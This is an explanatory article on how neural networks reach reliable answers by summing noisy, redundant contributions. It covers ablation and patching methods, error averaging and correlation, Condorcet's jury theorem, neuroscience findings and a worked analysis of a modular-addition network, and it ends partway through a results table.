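# How neural networks compute reliably with noisy and redundant components

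## What does it mean for a network to have noisy, redundant components?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, whose settings are adjusted during training until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Some trained networks answer reliably even though no single unit works out the answer. Each unit's contribution slightly favors the correct answer but also contains a good deal of error. When the network adds the contributions together, the errors largely cancel and the correct answer comes out ahead, often by more than necessary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, find this arrangement in small networks that do arithmetic and, in a messier form, in language models.

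### Neurons, layers, heads and logits

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. With weights 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the neuron outputs 2. The inputs 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it outputs 0. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel, such as a hundred neurons that all receive the pixels of one photograph. Their hundred outputs become the inputs to the next layer.

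Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back. The layers alternate between two types. MLP layers consist of neurons and work on one token position at a time, while attention layers consist of attention heads, which move information between positions. For example, given "The Colosseum is in", a head might carry information about the Colosseum to the last word, where the model has to produce the next one. Programmers usually write the heads of a layer as one matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum of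 separate head outputs, so each head's contribution can be examined separately.

At the end, the model computes a score for every token it could produce. Each token in the vocabulary has its own fixed vector, and the model multiplies this vector with the final stream vector entry by entry and adds up the products (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The sum is the token's logit, its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its highest-scoring rival.

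Here is an invented case with two-number vectors, where "Rome" has the vector (1, 1) and its strongest rival, "Paris", has (1, 0.5).

| What enters the residual stream | Vector | Adds to "Rome" | Adds to "Paris" | Adds to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector of the token | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One attention head | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One MLP layer | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
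| Sum | (0.5, 3) | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The margin splits into contributions just as the stream does, although real transformers rescale the stream before the last step, so the split is exact only if that scaling is held fixed. The starting vector can also contribute. Elhage and colleagues point out that the direct path from a token to the output helps "Obama" to follow "Barack" with no layer involved. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to probabilities for measuring contributions like these. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on what the other components have already added.

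A component here is any part of a network that a researcher studies or removes as a unit, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a connection between them.

### A detector, and a sum that no member gets right

A network would be easiest to explain if each neuron represented a single feature, or property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve and another for a dog's snout. Some neurons in real vision networks come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. More often, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a pattern across many neurons. A network can even represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition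 causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add whole numbers modulo 23, as on a clock with 23 hours, where 15 + 12 makes 4. After training, each neuron's output weights follow a cosine wave across the 23 possible answers. An active neuron therefore raises the logits of about half the answers and lowers the rest, so no neuron stands for a single answer such as 4. On some inputs, an active neuron lowers the logit of the correct answer. The network still gets the sum right because the neurons' waves line up best at the correct answer, which makes their sum largest there.

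Each neuron in such a network contributes a specific wave, and only the sum of these waves gives the answer, so looking for a single neuron that acts as a detector would be futile.

### Two senses of noise

A trained network running on ordinary hardware has fixed weights, and the same input, processed in the same way, gives the same activations every time. Its neurons are therefore not noisy in the sense of misfiring at random. In a simple check in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a graphics processor repeats one large matrix multiplication a thousand times, and the results agree to the last bit.

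Chatbots give different replies to the same question mainly because a separate step, after the network has calculated its logits, usually draws the next token from the resulting probabilities with a pseudo-random number generator. Rounding has a smaller effect. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result, and on servers that handle many requests together, the order changes with the size of the batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured this on a small language model in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. Running each text alone twice changed none of 32,640 token choices. Running it in a batch of 32 shifted the gap between the top two logits in roughly half of the choices, but changed the chosen token in only 62 (0.19%). The gap was within 0.05 in all 62, compared with about 4% of choices overall. (This gap is the margin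 whenever the top token is the correct one.) *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, in models that reason at length, a changed token early in a long answer can change the text that follows.

So noise in a trained network means the part of a component's contribution that does not favour the correct answer. Suppose a head adds 0.9 to the margin on one prompt, −0.6 on another and 0.3 on a third. On average it helps, by 0.2. Running the same prompt again reproduces the head's error exactly, so the error varies only between inputs or between heads. Across many inputs or heads, these errors may scatter much as random draws would, which is why the mathematics of averaging is useful here. But they are not guaranteed to be independent, so independence has to be checked in each network.

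Neuroscientists use "noise" to mean random variation. In *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*, noise is the variation in measured activity across repeats of nominally the same event, and the signal is the average over very many repeats. By that definition, a deterministic network has no noise, while brains have a lot. According to *Stimulus encoding by specific inactivation of cortical neurons*, individual neurons in the visual cortex of mice responded to their preferred stimulus 62% of the time, while ensembles, which are groups of neurons active together, did so 91% of the time.

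Some hardware is also physically noisy. Memristor chips store each weight as the resistance of a tiny device, and reading the device twice gives two slightly different values. In *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications*, Rudge, Dold and colleagues (2025) simulated such chips for spacecraft, with average read noise of about 1% or 2% depending on the device. They repeated each layer's calculation and averaged the results, and also spread each weight over several devices. Together, these changes reduced the error from about 0.3 to 0.007 in a network that maps an asteroid's density. The best conventional result was 0.003.

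In a network with random noise, repeating a calculation and averaging the results reduces the error because each repeat brings a fresh error. A deterministic network makes the same error every time it repeats a calculation, so the averaging has to be over different components instead. The mathematics is otherwise similar, and both kinds of averaging work less well when the errors tend to go in the same direction. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* describes a proposal by the neuroscientists Shadlen and Newsome that the brain reduces noise by pooling about 100 neurons with similar responses. It also describes a finding by Averbeck and colleagues that, under certain circumstances, even weak correlations between pairs of neurons can make a large population lose much of its information.

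### Four things called redundancy

Broadly, a network is redundant if more of its components contribute to an answer than the answer requires. People use the word for at least four different arrangements, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Engineers can make a network redundant by copying its components exactly. *Interpretable rule-based learning in an autonomous thermodynamic network* (2026) describes logic gates built from physically noisy neurons, in which an excitation means False and silence means True. The usual fault is a neuron that stays silent when it should not. A gate with several identical neurons gives a wrong True only if all of them stay silent, so if one neuron fails this way with probability p, a gate with N neurons does so with probability p^N. At p = 0.1, three neurons reduce the error rate to one in a thousand. Each added copy makes a wrong False more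 likely, since one stray excitation is enough to cause it, but in these gates that fault was rarer by several orders of magnitude. In *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance* (2024), using three working copies of each row of weights on real devices brought accuracy to within 1% of the software version. These gains depend on the copies failing independently. In a deterministic network, duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves their total output unchanged, including any error, so the second copy gives some protection against losing one of the pair but does not improve accuracy.

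In the network that adds, He and colleagues found that the 512 noisy neurons have waves with different frequencies and shifts, so their errors fall on different wrong answers and cancel in the sum. They liken this to majority voting. The cancellation depends on differences between the neurons that would count as defects if the neurons were meant to be exact copies.

A dormant backup contributes little or nothing until something else fails. Language models seem to contain something similar. In an example that Heimersheim and Nanda discuss, John and Mary go to a shop, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it. Certain heads supply "Mary", and when researchers disable one of them, a backup head that had not been doing this job takes over part of it.

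In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different parts can do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that it is found at every level of biological organisation. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates it with a boat that has both sails and oars, in contrast to one with two identical engines. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated networks of nerve cells that produce the same rhythm even though their ion channels and synapses are quite different.

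Degenerate parts can each do the job alone, as oars alone can move a boat. Degeneracy is easy to confuse with cancellation among different contributors because the parts differ in both, but in cancellation the parts have to work together, so one neuron from the addition network cannot add by itself. A part can be both a backup and degenerate, since "backup" describes when it acts and "degenerate" describes how it is built. A backup could therefore be a copy of the part it replaces or something quite unlike it.

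### Taking parts out and swapping them

Researchers learn what a component does by interfering with it and watching the network's output. Ablation replaces the component's output with an uninformative value, which can be chosen in several ways. Suppose a neuron's activations on three typical prompts are 4, 5 and 6. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to the average, 5, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another prompt picked at random.

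Setting this neuron to zero is often the most disruptive choice, because it is never at 0 in normal use and later layers have not been trained on what follows. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that, unlike zero ablation, mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. A researcher can therefore remove the information about which name appears without also removing the information that the text is English. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that mean and resample ablation also differ from each other, since mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many insertions. If a later neuron fires only when this one exceeds 5.5, it never fires under mean ablation but fires a third of the time under resampling.

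Activation patching is more selective. The researcher saves an activation from a run on one input and inserts it during a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which differ only in the landmark, so any patch that moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris" must involve the landmark. Patching from an altered prompt into the original tests whether the model needed the component's normal activation, and is a form of resample ablation with a carefully chosen source. Patching from the original into the altered prompt tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer.

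When a researcher patches a component by replacing its value, the components before it run as usual and every later one computes with the changed value, according to the formal definition in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). Because the change affects later components, the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) separates direct, indirect and total effects. The direct effect is what a component adds straight to a logit through the residual stream. The indirect effect runs through later components, and the total effect includes both.

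A component's direct effect on the output can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The head may have no direct effect on that logit, but the model can't produce the answer without it.

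A circuit is a subset of the network's heads, neurons and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour. Definitions differ on whether a circuit must be minimal, which matters a good deal for redundant networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph responsible for a task, while Heimersheim and Nanda typically claim only that the parts they have found are sufficient, not that they are minimal.

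Faithfulness measures how closely a proposed circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If the full network has an average margin of 3.0 and the circuit alone has a margin of 2.7, the circuit recovers 90%. This figure depends on the ablation method. If activations outside the circuit are replaced with their means instead of zeros, those parts still supply whatever is constant across the prompts, so the circuit doesn't have to. The circuit's size also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda find it more impressive to recover 80% of the performance with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%.

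These tools suit a network in which one component performs each step, but they are harder to apply when components are noisy and redundant. If the correct answer has a larger margin than it needs, how many components can fail, and how large a disturbance can the rest absorb, before another answer scores higher? If removing one component leaves the answer unchanged, did that component do nothing, or were the others' contributions enough without it? And if no single component computes the answer but many different subsets might suffice, should an explanation name particular components at all, or describe how the contributions combine?

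## How can parts that are each wrong add up to a right answer?

Suppose 100 components each add a number to the margin on every input. Each component adds 1 on average across inputs, but on any one input its contribution typically differs from that average by about 3, so one component might add 5 while another adds −4. The network answers correctly whenever the 100 numbers add up to more than zero.

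If the contributions follow a bell curve, a single component has the wrong sign on about 37% of inputs. If the components' errors are also independent, the sum of all 100 has the wrong sign on only about 0.04% of inputs.

### The square-root law

Let N be the number of components, m the average contribution of each, and s the standard deviation of its error, or the error's typical size. The average contributions all have the same sign and add up to N × m, while the errors have mixed signs and partly cancel. To find how much error remains, we can square the sum of the errors and average the result over many inputs. The square contains N squared errors, which average s² each, and products of different errors. When the errors are independent, the positive and negative products balance and average zero. The average of the square is then N × s², so the typical size of the total error is the square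 root, s√N.

In the example, the signal is 100 × 1 = 100 and the typical error is 3 × √100 = 30. The network goes wrong only when the total error falls below −100, which is more than three standard deviations from zero. The ratio of signal to error is √N × m/s, so doubling it takes four times as many components.

High precision therefore requires many parts. Medler and Dawson (1994), in *Training redundant artificial neural networks*, describe Calvin's proposal that the brain evolved many redundant timing neurons because early humans threw things at prey. Doubling the distance of a throw requires timing the release eight times as precisely, which is more than a single neuron can manage. By the square-root law, that takes 64 times as many independent neurons.

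The same law shows how little the loss of a few components matters. With 90 of the 100 left, the error rate is about 0.08%, and with 50 left it is about 0.9%. Someone who deleted half the components and tried the network on twenty inputs would probably see no mistakes at all. (These percentages assume a bell curve. Sums of many independent errors tend towards that shape, but the fit is poorest for rare, large deviations, so a real network with the same m and s could do noticeably better or worse than 0.04%.)

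The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a voting version of this argument in 1785. His jury theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If the members are right or wrong independently, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a larger group is more reliable, and its reliability approaches certainty as it grows. John von Neumann later used majority votes to get reliable logic from unreliable gates.

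A vote ignores how large each contribution is, which makes it less accurate. If 101 jurors are each right 63% of the time, like the components above, the majority is wrong about 0.4% of the time, roughly nine times as often as the sum of 100 contributions. However, a larger majority is more likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by d votes is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where each voter is right with probability p and wrong with probability q. If 14 voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but 84.5% of the time when the split is 8 to 6 and 99.4% when it is 10 to 4.

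### What shared errors do

Independence is the assumption that carries most of the weight here. If two components tend to err in the same direction on the same inputs, the product of their errors no longer averages zero. It averages r × s², where r is the correlation between the errors: 1 if they always move together, 0 if they are unrelated. The square of the summed errors contains N(N − 1) such products, so its average becomes

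N s² (1 + (N − 1) r).

A correlation of r = 0.1 is weak by most standards, but with 100 components it makes the bracketed term 10.9. The typical total error rises from 30 to 99, which is about as large as the signal, and the network is wrong on about 16% of inputs.

| Components | Signal | Typical error, independent | Wrong answers, independent | Typical error, r = 0.1 | Wrong answers, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
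| 1 | 1 | 3 | 37% | 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 15% | 13.1 | 22% |
| 50 | 50 | 21.2 | 0.9% | 51.5 | 17% |
| 90 | 90 | 28.5 | 0.08% | 89.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 0.04% | 99.0 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 94.9 | practically none | 953 | 15% |

Adding components barely helps in the last column because the ratio of signal to error cannot rise above m/(s√r), which is 1.05 in this example. Ten independent components reach the same ratio.

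The ceiling comes from the part of each error that all the components share. The rest of each error is specific to one component and mostly cancels in the sum, but the shared part grows as fast as the signal does. At r = 0.1, the shared part is below −1 on about 15% of inputs. On those inputs the average component favours the wrong answer, so adding components makes the network more likely to give that answer.

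The last column also shows why the results of deleting parts of a network can be misleading. Removing half of the 100 components raises the error rate from about 16% to 17%, so the network would look extremely redundant, even though that redundancy has improved its accuracy very little. A network may hardly change as components are removed because their errors average out well, or because the components mostly repeat one another, including their mistakes.

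In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. Dividing nine by the bracket in the formula, 1 + 8 × 0.391, gives 2.18, so the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

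Voters' errors can be correlated even if the voters never influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that secret ballots do not make votes statistically independent, because jurors hear the same witnesses and share the same concepts. If a witness lies convincingly, many jurors will make the same error. Components of a network can also make correlated errors when they read the same residual stream. If an earlier layer writes the wrong name to the stream, the error passes to every later component that uses the name.

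Condorcet's theorem requires votes to be independent and each juror to be more likely right than wrong, and these conditions are hard to meet together. Votes could be independent once the jurors' shared evidence is held fixed, but the encyclopedia points out that this evidence is sometimes misleading, and each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) illustrates this with a model in which all voters have the same chance of being right in a given case, but that chance varies between cases. If the chance ranges from 0 to 1, and the likelihood of each value is proportional to the value itself, a single voter is right two thirds of the time and an infinitely large crowd is right three quarters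 of the time.

Average correlation alone does not determine how often the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that this can differ greatly even between groups with identical correlations between pairs of voters. The formula above gives the exact size of the total error, but calculating an error rate also requires knowing how the total error is distributed, and strongly shared errors need not follow a bell curve.

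### Errors that cancel exactly

In the example, the total error keeps growing as components are added, but more slowly than the signal, so averaging reduces the relative error without ever removing it. Errors can cancel completely if the components are arranged so that their errors always sum to zero.

Three identical sine waves shifted a third of a cycle apart sum to zero at every moment. At one moment their heights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a twelfth of a cycle later they are about 0.87, −0.87 and 0. This cancellation doesn't rely on averaging many random errors. He and colleagues found approximately this arrangement in their network that adds numbers, where neurons of the same frequency have shifts spread almost evenly over the cycle.

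The errors cancel exactly when their correlation is −1/(N − 1), which makes the bracket in the formula zero. For 100 components, this correlation is about −0.01. A researcher comparing components two at a time could easily mistake this for zero and conclude that the errors were independent. Even half of it, −0.005, would cut the example's error rate from one in 2,300 to about one in 700,000. A correlation of +0.01 would raise the error rate to 0.9%, as much as deleting half the components would.

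Balanced errors still largely cancel after random removals. Suppose 100 errors, each typically about 3 in size, sum to zero. Removing one leaves a total error only as large as the one removed. Removing 50 at random leaves a typical total error of about 15, compared with 21 for 50 independent components. Non-random removals can do more harm, because removing every component that errs upwards on some input leaves nothing to offset the downward errors.

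### Units that learn together

Condorcet's jurors decide separately, but training adjusts a network's components together. A component that is usually wrong by itself can therefore be useful because it offsets the mistakes of others.

Suppose component A adds 4 to the margin on half of all inputs and −2 on the rest. Component B adds −3.2 when A adds 4, and 2.8 when A adds −2. B lowers the margin on average, and either component alone would be wrong on half of the inputs. But together they always add 0.8, and the answer is right whenever the total is positive. A trained network therefore doesn't need to meet either of Condorcet's assumptions, that the components are independent and that each is right more often than wrong.

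A theory of voting classifiers from the 1990s fits this situation better. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) examined programs that classify an example by letting many decision trees vote. On a dataset of letters, a single tree misclassified 13.8% of new examples. A thousand trees, each trained on a random sample of the data, misclassified 6.6%. Boosting, which trains each new tree with more weight on the examples that earlier trees misclassified, reduced the error to 3.1%.

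After five rounds of boosting, the vote classified every training example correctly, but its error on new examples was 8.4%. Surprisingly, that error kept falling for hundreds of rounds, even though there were no training mistakes left to correct. Schapire and colleagues explained this with the margin, which is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong one. The proportion of training examples with margins below 0.5 fell from 7.7% after five rounds to zero after 100.

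They also proved a bound for any weighted vote, whatever method trained the voters. The share of new examples that the vote gets wrong is at most the share of training examples with margins below some threshold θ, plus a penalty. Leaving out constants and a small term for the confidence level, the penalty is (1/θ) × √(log n × log H / n), where n is the number of training examples and H is the number of different voters that the learning method could have produced. The penalty does not depend on the number of voters in the final vote, so it is no larger for a thousand trees than for five.

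The proof also shows redundancy in the vote, because when the margin is large, most random samples of a moderate number of voters would give the same answer as the full vote. If an example has a margin of 0.5 and 200 voters are drawn at random, in proportion to their weights and with repeats allowed, the chance that the sample's margin is below 0.25 is at most 0.2%. This holds even if the voters' errors are strongly correlated, because the randomness comes from drawing the sample. The full vote can still be wrong by a large margin if voters share a mistake. Margins on the training data support a conclusion about accuracy on new examples only if those examples come from the same source.

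Schapire and colleagues admit that their bounds are too loose for practical predictions. Logit margins also lack the fixed scale of voting margins, which lie between −1 and 1. Doubling all the output weights doubles a network's logit margin without making the network more reliable, so the margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights or of the errors. Schapire and colleagues mention a similar bound by Bartlett for neural networks with small weights.

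Medler and Dawson tested whether redundancy helps when the parts learn together. They used a small network with two hidden neurons to steer a simulated robot arm. For the redundant version, they made five copies, gave each its own random starting weights, and trained all five as one network with shared outputs. The redundant network's typical squared error was 0.355, compared with 0.892 for the single network. On a second task, detecting parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones), the redundant networks always learned the solution, while the single ones sometimes failed. But five copies have five times as many hidden neurons, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from averaging and how much from size.

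### Why one neuron can predict an animal's choice

In monkeys and other animals, a single sensory neuron often distinguishes two stimuli about as well as the whole animal does. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome called this a puzzle, because an animal that pools many neurons should do far better than any one of them. Their answer was that trial-to-trial noise is correlated across neurons, and this shared error limits how much pooling can help.

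The activity of one neuron sometimes predicts which option an animal will choose, even when the stimulus stays the same. This can happen because neurons share some of their error, so each neuron's error is correlated with the total error. In the 100-component example with r = 0.1, that correlation is 0.33, and it never falls below √r, about 0.32, however many components are added. If the errors were independent, it would be 1/√N, or 0.1, and would shrink towards zero as components were added.

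When the brain combines its neurons in the best possible way, the correlation between a neuron and the choice equals how well that neuron distinguishes the stimuli, divided by how well the animal does (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021, *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*). In the example, one component has a signal-to-error ratio of 0.33 and the correlated sum has 1.01, and dividing the first by the second gives the same 0.33 as before. Experimenters can test this general rule one neuron at a time, without recording the whole population at once.

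Another possible explanation is that the neurons might carry plenty of separate information, which the brain combines badly because it doesn't allow for their correlations. *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* (Pitkow, Liu and colleagues, 2015) compared the two accounts using recordings from monkeys that judged whether they were moving slightly left or right. In the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei, which process balance and movement, and in one area of the cortex, the data fitted the account in which neurons share noise and the brain combines their signals nearly optimally. Pitkow said that any individual neuron's guess was only slightly worse than the animal's, according to Neuroscience News' *Output of Single Neurons Can Predict Behavior on Perceptual Tests*.

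Neurons in a second cortical area, the ventral intraparietal area, had particularly large correlations with the monkeys' choices, yet this area does not appear to influence the behaviour. A neuron can share its noise with the neurons that drive a choice without driving the choice itself, so a correlation with choice is weak evidence that a neuron helps cause it.

Some of the shared noise probably comes from the senses. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that neurons in the cortex receive their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise. According to Pitkow, the inner ear's balance organs have only about 6,000 sensors. If their combined signal is slightly off, the cortex receives the same input that a slightly different movement would produce, so averaging over more cortical neurons can't remove the error.

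Shared noise is harmful only if it resembles the signal. Suppose one neuron fires more for leftward motion and another for rightward motion, and a change in alertness raises both by the same amount. Subtracting one neuron's activity from the other's removes the change. The neurons' activities are positively correlated, but their contributions to the decision have opposite errors. The r in the formula describes contributions after weighting, so correlated activations in a network, artificial or biological, do not by themselves show that averaging will fail.

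Studies disagree about whether shared noise caps the information in the mouse visual cortex. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* used recordings of hundreds of neurons and found signs of such a cap. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed between 17,631 and 21,469 neurons in each of five mice as the mice viewed stripes tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. The largest components of the shared noise overlapped with the signal, but too little to stop the information from growing as more neurons were counted. In one mouse, they estimate that doubling the number of neurons would multiply the information by about 1.4, whereas it would double if the neurons were independent.

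The newer analysis covers far more neurons, but its conclusion about unlimited growth extrapolates a fitted trend to populations larger than anyone has recorded. Both studies find that correlated noise makes the neurons redundant. Moosavi and colleagues accept that there is still a limit, because the cortex cannot hold more information about the stripes than the retina sends it.

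## How does a trained network do this when it adds numbers modulo p?

The averaging argument shows that many noisy contributions can produce a reliable result if their errors cancel. We can see exactly how the errors cancel in the network that He and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 23, because a formula gives each neuron's signal and error.

The two numbers each run from 0 to 22, which makes 529 possible questions. Sums above 22 wrap round, so 17 + 9 gives 3. Each of the network's 512 neurons has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. A neuron adds its input weights for the two numbers, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by each of its output weights. The logit of an answer is the sum of all 512 neurons' products for that answer.

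### Frequency and phase

The weights start out random. After training, a neuron's 23 input weights, plotted in order, trace an almost perfect cosine wave. The wave's frequency k is the number of full cycles it completes over the 23 numbers, and its phase φ is how far through its cycle it is at the number 0. The input weight for the number n is

α cos(ωn + φ), where ω = 2πk/23.

Here α is the height of the wave and ω is the angle it advances from one number to the next, where 2π is a full cycle. Only 11 frequencies are available, because a wave with 12 cycles takes the same values at whole numbers as a wave with 11 cycles and a suitable phase, a wave with 13 cycles matches one with 10 in the same way, and so on.

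The neuron's output weights form a second wave with the same frequency and exactly twice the phase. The output weight for the answer j is β cos(ωj + 2φ), where β is the wave's height. The phase is doubled in all 512 neurons.

### What one neuron contributes

He and colleagues do the algebra for neurons that square their input instead of applying the ReLU, which is much simpler and, as their tests show, close enough. Given x and y, the neuron's input is α cos(ωx + φ) + α cos(ωy + φ), and the square of this is

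2α² cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)].

The sum x + y appears here because squaring multiplies the wave at x by the wave at y, and multiplying cosines adds their angles. The neuron then multiplies this result by its output weight for j. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference between their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. In the difference, 2φ − 2φ vanishes, which is why the output phase has to be double the input phase. The neuron's contribution to the logit of j is therefore

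a cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)],

where a = α²β. The term cos(ω(x + y − j)) is the signal. It doesn't depend on the phase, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when j is the correct answer. The other two terms are errors that depend on the phase. The 2φ term can be twice as large as the signal, and the 4φ term can be as large as the signal.

A neuron cannot do this task by itself. Its output weights are fixed, so the question changes only the size of its wave of contributions, not the position of the peak. A squaring neuron used alone would give the same answer to all 529 questions and be right on 23 of them. But the size of the wave is informative because, for a given difference between x and y, the wave is largest when x + y is close to the answer where it peaks.

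### How three neurons cancel their errors

Suppose three neurons have frequency 1 and phases 0, π/3 and 2π/3, and the input is 3 + 7. Their output waves peak at the answers 0, 15 and 8, so none peaks at the correct answer, 10. The table shows the bracketed terms for the correct answer, rounded to two decimals. The factor outside the brackets is the same for all three neurons.

| Phase | Signal | 2φ term | 4φ term | Total |
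|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.83 | 0.68 | −0.15 |
| π/3 | 1 | 0.23 | −0.97 | 0.25 |
| 2π/3 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.29 | 2.90 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One neuron lowers the logit of the correct answer and another barely raises it, but the neurons' contributions add up to exactly three times the signal. The same cancellation happens for every other answer, so the combined contribution to answer j is proportional to cos(ω(10 − j)), which is largest at j = 10. Similarly, three people who each pull a ring in one fixed direction can move it in any direction by varying how hard they pull.

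The errors cancel because doubling or quadrupling the three phases gives angles a third of a cycle apart. Two neurons of equal strength could not cancel both the 2φ and 4φ terms. The 2φ terms cancel only if the phases differ by π/2, and the 4φ terms are then a full cycle apart and add up.

Suppose a frequency has N neurons with evenly spread phases, and we remove one. The signal falls from N to N − 1. The neurons' errors cancelled before the removal, so the remaining error is as large as the removed neuron's own, which is at most 2 + 1 = 3. If the frequency started with three neurons, an error of up to 3 against a signal of 2 can easily change the answer. In the trained network, 512 neurons share 11 frequencies, so each frequency has about 46 neurons, and removing one leaves an error of at most 3 against a signal of about 45.

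### Why the network uses eleven frequencies

In exact arithmetic, three squaring neurons with one frequency would answer all 529 questions correctly, but sometimes by a tiny margin. At frequency 1, the answer next to the correct one receives 96% as much signal. The factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2) also shrinks every contribution when x and y are nearly half a cycle apart, and it falls to 0.005 when they differ by 11. On the worst questions, the three neurons' margin would be about 0.0005a.

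The answers that are hardest to tell apart differ between frequencies. At frequency 5, they are 14 steps apart, because 5 × 14 is 70, one more than a multiple of 23. Adding the cosines for all 11 frequencies removes these near-ties, because the sum of cos(ωz) is 11 when z is a multiple of 23 and −0.5 for every other whole number z.

The shrinking factor doesn't depend on the phase, so spreading the phases can't remove it. He and colleagues trace its effect in an online walkthrough of their paper. Multiplying the signal by the factor gives

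½cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ¼cos(ω(2x − j)) + ¼cos(ω(2y − j)).

When the network adds up the frequencies, each of these waves turns into a sharp peak. One peak is at the correct answer, and two false peaks, half as high, are at 2x and 2y. Proposition 4.2 in the paper gives the full result for any odd prime p. If each frequency has N neurons, the logit of answer j is

(aN/2) × [−1 + (p/2) × 1(j = x + y) + (p/4) × 1(j = 2x) + (p/4) × 1(j = 2y)],

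where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true modulo p and 0 if it is false. For 3 + 7 modulo 23, this gives:

| Answer | Why it gets this score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Correct answer | 5.25aN |
| 6 and 14 | False peaks at 2 × 3 and 2 × 7 | 2.375aN |
| The other 20 | Background | −0.5aN |

The margin over the false peaks is aNp/8, or 2.875aN here. If x and y are equal, both false peaks fall on the correct answer, and the margin rises to 11.5aN. With 46 neurons per frequency, the smaller margin is about 132a. Removing any one neuron would change the gap between two logits by at most 8a, so every answer would stay the same.

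The proposition assumes that every frequency has the same number of neurons, that all neurons have the same strength, and that the phases in each frequency are balanced. The paper's definition of these conditions seems to contain two misprints. It requires the exponential of a sum of phases to be zero, which is impossible. The sums of the exponentials, Σ exp(2iφ) and Σ exp(4iφ), should be zero instead, as in the walkthrough. The definition also gives the shared strength as αβ², but it should be α²β, because the neuron squares its input weights and uses its output weights once. Neither misprint affects the logits above.

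### Testing the explanation on the network

The trained network uses ReLU, while the proposition is about squaring. To check whether this difference matters, He et al. replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining.

| Function | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 100% |
| \|x\|, x², x⁴, x⁸ | 100% |
| eˣ and log(1 + e²ˣ) | 100% |
| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

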